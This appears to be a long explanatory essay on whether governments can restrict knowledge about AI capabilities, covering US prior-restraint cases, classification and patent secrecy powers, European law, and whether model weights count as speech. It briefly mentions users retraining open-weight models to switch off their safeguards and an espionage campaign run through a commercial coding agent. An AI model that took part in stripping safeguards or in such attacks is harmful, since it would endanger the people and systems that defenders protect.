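# Government control of knowledge about AI capabilities: its legal and practical limits, and how defenders prepare

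## The kinds of knowledge about AI, and the argument that governments cannot restrict it

Capability information is information about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, or how to build a system that can do it. Some of it is dangerous because a model that helps a programmer repair a program can also help a criminal break into one. Governments therefore try to restrict who has it, through secrecy rules, export licences and orders to individual companies. Whether they can succeed is disputed, because much of the knowledge is in published papers and downloadable files, developers in several countries produce it, and one country's restrictions do not bind the others. The dispute matters to defenders, meaning the security teams, software makers and public agencies that would have to withstand an attack, because they need to know beforehand what attackers will soon be able to do.

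### Five kinds of knowledge

The term "AI knowledge" is too broad to settle whether governments can restrict it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) pointed out that AI researchers can release their work by degrees, from basic insights through code and datasets to trained networks and easy-to-use tools, and that each degree helps different people. For purposes of control, it is useful to distinguish five kinds of knowledge, including model weights and hosted access. Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained model work; anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Hosted access is use of a model that stays on its developer's servers.

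| Kind | Who holds it first | How it spreads | Recall after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas and methods | University and company researchers | People read, talk and change jobs | Impossible |
| Source code | The programmers who write it | Exact copying of text files | Websites can remove it; existing copies stay |
| Model weights | The developer that trained the model | Exact copying of very large files | Websites can remove them; existing copies stay |
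| Hosted access | The developer, which admits customers | Customers receive answers, never the model | The developer can cut it off |
| Findings about what a model can do | The developer, then outside testers and users | One sentence is enough | Impossible |

The ability to find unreported software flaws has passed through all five. An attacker can break in through such a flaw, but a software maker who learns of it first can close it with an update, called a patch.

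The idea of using AI to search programs for flaws is public, and a government helped develop it. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, report in *Sovereign by necessity* that the competing systems could find and patch flaws in real open-source projects on their own. Ideas that a company keeps secret are not much safer. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that secret training methods are often compact enough to be hard to guard. Outsiders can also rediscover them with little computing power. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the techniques behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half had needed less computing power than eight H100s, a standard AI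 chip, can supply. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. The need for large experiments does slow outsiders down, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which takes a bigger, more visible cluster. Scher guesses that if the leading developers published and leaked nothing, everyone else would be perhaps several months behind.

Source code leaves the recipient less to work out. For flaw-finding, the important code is often the program wrapped around a model, which gives the model tools and a task. Google's Big Sleep is an agent of this kind, an AI system that acts through software tools. In July 2025 it identified a critical flaw in the SQLite database engine that only attackers had known about, in time for a patch. Keeping such a program private gives limited protection, because others can write their own. In November 2025 Anthropic,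 which develops the Claude models, disclosed an espionage campaign whose operators had built a framework around Anthropic's commercial coding agent. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the tools as unsophisticated and largely open source.

A model's weights contain its capability. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such a release one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), users have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to switch off their safeguards. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*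 describes as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere.

Open-weight models already have some flaw-related skill. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one called Kimi K3, and British and American government testers tried it on a related skill, turning 41 recent browser flaws into working attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. K3 reached the most serious outcome on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models did so on 20 on average. K3 is also very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights). Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to stay mostly with well-resourced groups, because running and adapting them takes so much hardware and expertise.

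Of the five, only hosted access stays under someone's control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, update safeguards, shut out a customer or retire the model. None of this works on a copy that someone has downloaded. When Anthropic first announced Mythos, a model good at finding software flaws, it gave access only to selected organisations that could use it for patching, as Masnick (2026) wrote on the technology site Techdirt. Governments can also restrict access through the company. In June 2026, a United States export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two later models for everyone. After a model is withdrawn, customers still have the answers they saved, and a competitor can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

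Another kind of knowledge is findings about what a model can do. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had, by itself, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. That statement contains no method, code or weights, but an attacker who reads it still learns that AI may be able to find such flaws.

### Why a warning can also instruct

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguishes several forms. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Code and weights belong in this category. An idea hazard needs no such detail, because a well-prepared developer who hears that a fission bomb is possible can work out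 the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to the most potent part of what is already public. Anthropic's statement about operating systems is both an idea hazard and an attention hazard, because rival developers learn from it that the capability is achievable and attackers learn where effort will be worthwhile.

Defenders learn the same two facts from the statement. A software maker who reads it can hire reviewers, clear a backlog of repairs and ship updates faster. If the developer stays silent to keep the facts from attackers, the maker won't learn them either unless the developer tells it privately. Bostrom notes that the more accurately defenders identify their own greatest weaknesses, the more an adversary would gain from reading their conclusions. Concealment can also backfire, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. Bostrom gives the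 example of Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he considers dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether attackers would have discovered the result anyway, whether they have the skill to use it, and whether a remedy exists and how fast it can reach everyone who needs it. On their analysis, publication most helps people who can apply a result but could not find it themselves. Publishing an ordinary software flaw tends to help defenders more, because the software's maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Publishing a flaw in locks is riskier because it is harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only full remedy was to stop using master keys.

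A finding about a model's skill at discovering flaws falls somewhere between these kinds of knowledge. Makers can patch each flaw the model finds, but patching doesn't remove its ability to find more. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect the immediate problem is that AI systems are already finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

### Who has the knowledge to begin with

A government could avoid some of this difficulty by classifying knowledge about AI as soon as it is produced. But that mostly happens outside government, so officials usually have to learn of the knowledge from a company before they can consider keeping it secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and companies and universities together made five. Universities produced 68.1 per cent of AI publications in 2024, compared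 with 12.4 per cent for government institutions and 11.5 per cent for companies. The list of models is a hand-picked selection, and countries differ (in China, government institutions wrote about a quarter of the papers). Even so, the position is close to the reverse of the wartime nuclear programme, which the US government paid for, directed and kept secret from the start. The Atomic Energy Act later made the design of nuclear weapons secret by default.

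### The argument, and three meanings of "cannot"

Set out in steps, the argument that governments cannot restrict AI knowledge runs like this:

1. The law bars most restrictions on publication.
2. Restrictions that are lawful do not hold for long.
3. Researchers' norms favour publication.
4. Defenders must therefore assume that capabilities will spread, and must depend on disclosure and monitoring to see them coming.

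The word "cannot" covers three different situations, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. A government *cannot lawfully* restrict knowledge if a court would strike the restriction down. It *cannot effectively* restrict knowledge if the order is valid but the knowledge gets out anyway. Sometimes it has both the authority and the means to restrict knowledge but *chooses not to*.

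Step 1 is a legal claim about publication. US export rules have long covered software, source code and the electronic transfer of technical data that is not public, as Tech Policy Press noted in *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. A researcher may therefore be free to publish a paper but need a licence to send the same material abroad while it is unpublished. Even if step 1 is entirely right, it protects the ideas and findings that people want to make public. It does much less for closed weights and hosted access, since their owners are not trying to publish anything.

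Step 2 is a claim about the effect of restrictions, and the best evidence for it comes from encryption. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the knowledge spread anyway, through academic publication and open-source software, until the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, says more generally that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

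That record concerns things people can copy. Users of a hosted model have nothing to copy, so a restriction on it has to fail some other way, most plausibly because a rival offers the same ability. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) gives this explanation for the end of the June 2026 order, which was in force for nearly three weeks. That explanation is open to doubt. The government lifted the order once Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards, so the restriction did not clearly fail.

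Governments have withdrawn some restrictions before anyone could learn whether they worked. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect. Neither a court nor smugglers had defeated the rule, so the case belongs under "chooses not to" and is weak evidence for step 2.

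The line between what a government cannot effectively restrict and what it chooses not to restrict also depends on how far it is willing to go. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check that countries are obeying a ban on frontier AI research (work that pushes the highest capability further), including paid whistleblowers, resident auditors and automated code review. Scher estimates, speculatively, that criminalising such research would reduce effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Secret data centres could defeat the scheme. No government has tried such a regime, but it is conceivable.

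Step 3 differs from the other two because it depends on what researchers want, and they can change their minds, as many at the frontier already have. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and only four with code that was fully open source. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or of their training data. Where this secrecy holds, it slows the spread that defenders are meant to expect under step 4 and removes some of the forewarning they are meant to rely on.

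The strength of step 4 depends on the kind of knowledge. It is very strong for published weights, since no law or order can retrieve the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public. Defenders then have only until a capability becomes widely available to prepare. The argument is weaker for hosted models, because a government may be able to keep a flaw-finding model away from most of the world for a while. During that time, the warning a software maker gets depends largely on what the model's developer decides to tell it.

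## Prior restraint: when US law lets the government stop research from being published

The argument that governments cannot restrict AI knowledge starts from the claim that the law bars most restrictions on publication. In the United States, that claim rests on the First Amendment, which forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech or of the press. Courts are most hostile to prior restraint, a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication rather than punishing it afterwards. Researchers who publish dangerous work may still be prosecuted, but the government can seldom persuade a judge to block publication.

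### The presumption against prior restraint

The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Prior Restraints*. The US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota law that let officials close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance. In 1927 The Saturday Press, a Minneapolis scandal sheet, had alleged that a gangster controlled gambling and bootlegging in the city and that the chief of police took part in graft. A state court used the law to permanently bar its publishers from producing another such periodical. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication. Officials whom the paper had libelled could still sue it afterwards. Hughes allowed a few exceptions, and the most relevant here is that a government at war may stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop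 ships or the location of soldiers.

One practical reason US law prefers punishment after publication to an injunction before it is that a jury at a later trial can read what was published and see what it led to. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction has to predict the harm, usually in a hurry and from the government's own account of the danger. If the judge blocks publication because of a wrong prediction, the public never sees the material.

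The Supreme Court applied the presumption to military secrets in 1971. Daniel Ellsberg, a former military analyst, had given the New York Times a top-secret history of American decision-making in Vietnam, known as the Pentagon Papers. The Nixon administration obtained a temporary order halting the newspaper's series, then sued the Washington Post. Seventeen days after the first article, the Court ruled for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* because the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying the restraint.

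The Court's joint opinion is only a few paragraphs long and does not explain what would meet that burden, so lawyers turn to the justices' separate opinions. Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no injunction against news at all. William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troop ship at sea. Potter Stewart believed the government was right about some of the documents, but could not say that releasing any of them would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Stewart's phrase has become the usual statement of the test, although only Byron White joined his opinion. Under either Brennan's or Stewart's version, the government must show that publication itself would almost certainly cause very serious harm, without a long chain of further events.

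White suggested in his separate opinion that a law authorising this kind of injunction might make a difference, but Congress had not passed one. He also warned that newspapers could still face criminal charges after defeating an injunction.

### The hydrogen bomb case

Eight years later the government had a statute to rely on. The Progressive, a political magazine, had commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, and its editor wanted the article to show that official secrecy was ineffective. On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those passages, but the magazine declined. The government sued on 8 March and obtained a temporary order blocking publication the next day.

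The statute was the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy's definition of *Restricted Data* under the Act covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it. Such information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, inside or outside government. James Goodale, a media lawyer, described this theory during the case in a newspaper column, *'Born Classified'* (1979). The government had to show only that the article fitted the definition and that the publisher had the state of mind the Act requires, not that anyone had stamped the material secret or that Morland had taken it from a government source. Under the U.S. Code, a person who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States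 can go to prison for life.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction that barred the magazine from publishing the technical passages of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb until a full trial. Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of gifted scientists. But only five countries had the weapon, and he found that the article contained vital concepts missing from the public literature, which could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and build a bomb sooner. The defendants argued that Morland's information was already public. Warren replied that picking out the relevant facts and combining them took skill, and that the result could disclose more than the scattered sources did.

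Judge Warren gave three reasons for not following the Pentagon Papers decision. That study contained historical information between three and twenty years old, the government had shown little danger from it beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had applied. He also cited a "disparity of risk": a later court could correct a mistaken injunction, but wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

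Before ruling, Warren offered both sides a panel of mediators. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, had suggested the panel. It had also warned the court that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, would produce the same conflict.

It soon emerged that two government weapons reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one of the reports disclosed all three concepts in dispute. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin kept the injunction anyway. Judge Warren held that the mistaken declassification did not put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read them.

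The case ended because of a letter about the bomb that Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had written to Senator Charles Percy. Copies reached several newspapers. On Saturday 15 September the Justice Department obtained an order against one of them, the Daily Californian in Berkeley. On Sunday another, the Madison Press Connection, printed the letter with a diagram and a list of key components. On Monday the government moved to drop both cases. In *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979), a wire report in The Daily Collegian, a government spokesman said that Hansen had exposed the three concepts that officials were trying to protect. The Progressive published Morland's article in November. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, told reporters that the case had cost the magazine $150,000 so far, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*.

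People on both sides of the secrecy debate cite this case, but it gives limited support to either. The injunction kept Morland's article out of print for six months, though a lawyer for the magazine took the government's retreat as proof that prior restraint does not work. The injunction failed because Hansen and the Press Connection were not parties to it, and nobody has shown whether the delay slowed any country's weapons programme. The case is also a weak precedent, because one trial judge made a preliminary ruling and the government gave up before an appeal court could review it.

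In United States v. Progressive, the 1979 case over an article about the hydrogen bomb, Judge Warren wrote that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. A government lawyer seeking to stop an AI paper would want to cite that remark, because Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI, and an AI result becomes Restricted Data only if it reveals something about nuclear weapons or materials. But Warren was writing about the most destructive weapon ever made, and a judge would have to be bold to extend his remark to a paper on machine learning.

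The government has also used the Atomic Energy Act to restrict private research without going to court. In 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* classified parts of a method for enriching uranium with lasers, which an Australian company had been developing since 1992. The Federation of American Scientists at first called this the only known use of the Act against privately generated information, but later published a correction because a current and a former official each recalled an earlier case. The correction also mentions a 1972 notice in which the Atomic Energy Commission told anyone who demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes to report it, so that officials could advise on classification. An AI version of the Act would probably need a similar reporting requirement.

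### Powers that do reach research

Outside the nuclear field, the government controls research mostly as an owner, employer or customer. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials can normally classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, and they cannot classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. Classification binds the employees and contractors who receive access, but it does not by itself stop a newspaper from publishing a document it obtains, which is why the government had to go to court over the Pentagon Papers.

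Former officials remain bound by agreements they signed to submit their writing for review before publication. Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) employee, published a book in 1977 about the fall of Saigon without submitting it to the agency first, although his employment agreement required him to. For the purposes of the lawsuit, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still enforced the agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) and awarded the government the book's profits, without requiring proof of direct and immediate damage. In a footnote, the Court added that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on its employees even without a signed agreement. A government scientist who tests AI models under similar terms would still have to submit papers for review years after leaving the job.

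Contracts and grants work in much the same way. A standard Defense Department clause forbids contractors from releasing even unclassified information about their work without written approval, except for fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The Constitution limits such conditions, though. In 1991, in a case brought by Stanford University, a federal judge in Washington struck down a contract term that let federal health officials block the release of preliminary findings about an artificial heart device. The case involved no national security secrets, so the ruling leaves the government more room to restrict publication in defence work.

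Private inventors can come under a secrecy order just by applying for a patent. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 requires the patent commissioner to issue one whenever the head of an interested agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, as a Federal Register (2025) notice explains. The inventor cannot get a patent or reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order. This standard is far easier for the government to meet than the one in the Pentagon Papers case, and an agency applies it without first going to a judge.

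The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect under the Invention Secrecy Act at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. Most orders cover inventions made with government support, but some fall on private inventors who had none. These made up 43 of the 85 new orders in the 2018 fiscal year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018), which considers them constitutionally suspect. As of 2013, the Federation knew of no court challenge to them. Outsiders can't tell how many orders concern AI, because the government has not released the criteria it now uses. The Act's biggest gap for AI research is that it applies only through the patent system, so it does not cover a researcher who posts a training method online and never seeks a patent.

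The government can also restrict speech because of who receives it. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American group, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers how to settle disputes peacefully and use international law. The United States had designated both as terrorist organisations, and federal law makes it a crime to give such organisations material support, including training and expert advice. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld the ban even for this peaceful teaching, reasoning that help of any kind can free a group's resources for violence. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States.

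*Holder* is the best modern precedent for restricting speech on security grounds, but it has little bearing on ordinary publication. The majority stressed that the law covered only support given to the two groups or coordinated with them, and left people free to speak and write about them. Someone who coaches a designated group in AI-assisted hacking therefore risks prison, but the Court did not decide whether Congress could ban posting the same lesson publicly.

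### A classification law for AI

Congress could try to fill the gap with a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether courts would uphold such a law. In the version it considers, agencies could classify AI research done outside government, and anyone who published that research would face consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information.

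Mark and Scher expect that a scheme to classify AI research would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test. The First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. Labelling a paper secret would achieve nothing unless the government also acted to stop its publication, which would be a classic prior restraint. To justify that, the government would need hard evidence that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. For nuclear research, it could cite the damage the bomb had already done. In September 2025, Mark and Scher found no comparable demonstration for AI, and no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. They therefore advise against blanket bans on research and would limit classification to work that could meet the test.

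No agency could start such a scheme on its own authority. Under what the Supreme Court calls the major questions doctrine, agencies need clear authorisation from Congress before they regulate matters of great economic or political significance. Mark and Scher considered whether the Defense Production Act would do, and concluded that Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, so that it is a poor basis for keeping research secret. They are more hopeful about requiring a licence to release a model, provided that the rules are clear, decisions are prompt, courts can review them and the government has to justify a refusal. They think *Holder* would help there, because it let the government rely on harms that had not yet happened. (Whether model weights count as speech at all is a separate dispute.)

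Enforcement would also be harder than for nuclear secrets, because people can begin AI research on a personal computer, while a bomb needs materials that the public cannot easily get. Prosecuting a leak may also confirm or reveal more of the secret at a public trial, and Mark and Scher note that agencies often deal with leaks administratively for that reason.

Mark did most of the analysis as a research fellow, with Scher as mentor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, says on its page for Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, that the subject is outside its team's expertise and that the analysis is a starting point. Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous AI. They also attribute Stewart's test to the whole Court, which makes the standard look more settled than it is. Their point about missing evidence is out of date, because a government could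 now show a judge models that find critical flaws in major operating systems. It would still have to prove that publishing a particular paper would lead directly to a disaster.

### One paper, three authors

Suppose someone has written a paper on a training method that sharply improves a model's ability to break into computer systems. The government's power to stop its publication depends much more on who wrote the paper than on how dangerous the method is.

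If the author is an independent academic with no government funding, the government has almost no legal means of stopping publication. It cannot classify the paper, because it neither owns nor controls it. It has no contract to enforce and no employment agreement like the one Snepp signed. It can impose a secrecy order only if the academic applies for a patent. Its remaining option is to seek an injunction, and it would probably lose. Before the paper could lead to any damage, somebody would have to obtain enough computing power, train a model with the method, find an unpatched flaw and decide to attack. Each of those steps makes the harm less direct and less certain. The government's best argument would be the one Warren accepted, that the paper lets others skip dead ends, but Warren could also rely on a statute, and his case concerned the hydrogen bomb.

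A judge might still grant a temporary order for a few days while both sides prepared their evidence, as judges did in 1971 and 1979. But officials would have to know about the paper in time to ask for one. In 1979 they knew because the magazine had sent them the draft. In 1971 the Times was publishing a series, so they could try to stop the remaining articles. If an academic uploads a complete paper without telling anyone, officials have no advance notice and no remaining articles to stop.

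The result is very different for a researcher on a restricted government contract. If the project is classified, the researcher has agreed to keep the work secret, and disclosing it can mean losing a security clearance or going to prison. If it is unclassified but the contract requires approval before release, publishing without approval is a breach. The government does not need to prove in either case that disaster would follow. It has the most control over research that it pays for on these terms, so its best researchers may be unable to warn outside defenders about what they have found. The terms bind only the people who accepted them. If a copy reaches a newspaper, the government must meet the Pentagon Papers test to stop publication, and if an unconnected laboratory discovers the same method, the contract gives the government no claim against it.

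A company that wants to publish research it funded itself is in nearly the same legal position as an academic. Corporations have speech rights, and a court would apply the same test to an injunction against publication. A court might protect commercial research somewhat less, as Mark and Scher suggest, but they cite no case that settles the point.

The company is more exposed in practice because it is more likely to want a patent. If it files first, an agency can have the invention declared secret before the paper appears. If it publishes first, American law gives it a year to file, but it would lose its patent rights in many other countries. Companies also tend to have contracts and licences they want to keep, so an official who asks for a delay may get one without any legal power to order it. Because the company chose to cooperate, such a delay is little evidence of what the government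 could have won in court.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law gives governments more power to stop publication than US law does. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but lets states restrict it for purposes that include national security, if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. The Convention does not ban prior restraint, although some countries, such as Germany, forbid censorship in their constitutions. In a 1991 case about British injunctions against newspapers over the memoir *Spycatcher*, the European Court of Human Rights said that prior restraints call for the most careful scrutiny. The court accepted the injunctions for the period before the book came out in the United States, but found that keeping them in force afterwards violated the Convention because the contents were no longer secret.

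Britain also punishes disclosure more readily. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, current or former members of the intelligence services commit a crime if they reveal information about intelligence work without authority, and they cannot argue that the disclosure served the public interest. British patent law, like American law, allows secrecy orders. An independent academic would still be in a fairly strong position. A British judge could stop the hacking paper on a weaker showing of harm than an American judge would need, but the government would first have to find a law that the academic was about to break. Breach of confidence, the ground it used against *Spycatcher*, does not apply to a researcher who worked out the method alone.

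## Whether model weights count as speech

A research paper is plainly speech, so a government that wants to block one must overcome the presumption against prior restraint. A file of model weights is harder to classify. A developer can post it online as easily as a paper, but it consists of billions of numbers, and people mostly use it to make a computer perform tasks. If posting it counts as speech, a law against posting it has to pass a constitutional test; otherwise, Congress can regulate weights much as it regulates other products.

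Courts first decide whether the First Amendment covers an activity. If it does, they decide how strong a justification the government needs. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that target speech for its content. Under this test, a law must be narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest, and most laws fail. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass. The law must further an important or substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not burden speech more than that interest requires, but the government doesn't have to show that it chose the least restrictive method. Where the First Amendment does not apply, a law normally needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose.

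### The cases on computer code

Both sides of the dispute over weights argue from older cases about software. Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and another program translates it into object code, which the computer runs.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Under the export controls on encryption, the State Department refused him permission to publish either the source code or a paper describing it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licence requirement was an invalid prior restraint because officials could delay publication indefinitely without clear criteria. The dissenting judge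 saw the code as a tool for building encryption. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the dispute became moot before they could. *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, though lawyers still cite it often.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. Because code can also make a computer perform tasks, the court chose intermediate scrutiny, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules would pass that test.

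In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley for posting online a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. They sued under a copyright law that bans trafficking in such tools. The Second Circuit accepted that both source and object code can be speech when one programmer shares them with another. It applied intermediate scrutiny and Corley lost, because the law applied to the program's ability to decrypt discs, not to anything it communicated.

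The longest-running dispute is over 3D-printed guns. In May 2013 Cody Wilson, founder of the Texas company Defense Distributed, posted files for printing a plastic pistol. Three days later the State Department told him to remove them, arguing that posting them exported technical data about weapons. *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020), written by one of the company's lawyers, reports that people downloaded the files more than 100,000 times before he took them down. Wilson sued in 2015 but failed to get a preliminary injunction. The Fifth Circuit upheld the denial, partly because nobody could undo the harm once the files were online, and did not decide whether the files were speech. The federal government settled in 2018, but a group of states persuaded another court to block the settlement.

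New Jersey also made it a crime to give such files to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The company challenged that law too, and lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held for the court that code can be speech, but that anyone who claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Judges have to consider the kind of code, its purpose, how people use it, and who is communicating with whom. Krause added that laws against distributing viruses or ransomware do not automatically violate programmers' freedom of expression.

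The company had listed its file types without explaining what each one did or conveyed, and it declined a chance to add details. The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech or what level of scrutiny would apply. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nonetheless concluded that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, if judges find it expressive enough.

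### The dispute over weights

Anyone with basic knowledge of Python can follow the source code of a small model, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading its weights and has to run the model or analyse it with other software. For this reason, the law professor Rozenshtein concluded in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that weights are instructions to machines and not a way for people to exchange ideas. Rozenshtein admits that no sharp line separates speech from other things, but places weights well on the non-speech side. Weights do not become speech just because researchers can learn from studying them. The legal scholar Orin Kerr pointed out that the best way to explain a padlock is to hand someone the padlock, which does not make padlocks speech. In *Krause* (2026), an appeals court relied on the essay in which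 Kerr made this point, so this part of the argument now has appellate support, at least for code.

Rozenshtein also joined Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in defending SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against a model's misuse unless they could reasonably rule out that it could help cause mass casualties. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, they argued that an automated training process, not a human, writes weights, and that no human can read them. They concluded that weights lack the particular message, likely to be understood by an audience, that the Supreme Court looks for in expressive conduct. They also argued that the bill restricted weights because of what a model can do, and compared it to a ban on outdoor fires during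 a drought, which is constitutional even though protesters can't burn effigies while it lasts. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats sharing weights as conduct.

Civil-liberties groups had already warned the US Commerce Department against that conclusion. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) told the department that it might have to tailor any policy on open models to the First Amendment. A joint letter led by the Center and Mozilla argued that export controls on publishing weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Because the letter relied on the source-code cases, it is open to Rozenshtein's objection that weights are nothing like source code.

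*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) avoids that objection by arguing that weights are data. Paradis treats the weights as a record of human writing, and the algorithms that run a language model as instructions, which the government has more freedom to regulate. Developers choose what writing goes in and how much each part counts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can be expressive, even when algorithms carry out the selection. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis therefore argues that courts should apply strict scrutiny to laws on the size, development or release of language models, but not to laws on models of protein folding or the game of Go.

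Paradis also answers the claim that nobody can read weights by arguing that nobody can read the marks on a compact disc either, but the music on it is still speech. The comparison is imperfect, because a disc player recovers a song that somebody recorded, while a language model produces text that nobody has written before. Paradis accepts that a model abstracts from its sources far more than a disc does, but finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference matter.

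Even if a court accepts that weights are partly expressive, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein expect safety rules to pass intermediate scrutiny, the test courts apply to laws that regulate what expressive code does, as in *Corley*. Their argument is persuasive for models that find software flaws. The Fox News and MSNBC models might be equally good at breaking into a browser, and a licence that depends on that skill would then treat them alike. Paradis would have a much stronger case against a law that required models to take a political line, as Chinese rules do.

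As Krause reads *Corley*, the Second Circuit presumed that object code is protected expression when programmers share it with each other, so Rozenshtein overstates when he writes that courts have avoided treating it that way. A court that looks closely at how weights are used might treat some releases differently from others. Researchers who send each other weights to study how a model works have a better claim to be exchanging ideas than a company that posts a finished product for customers.

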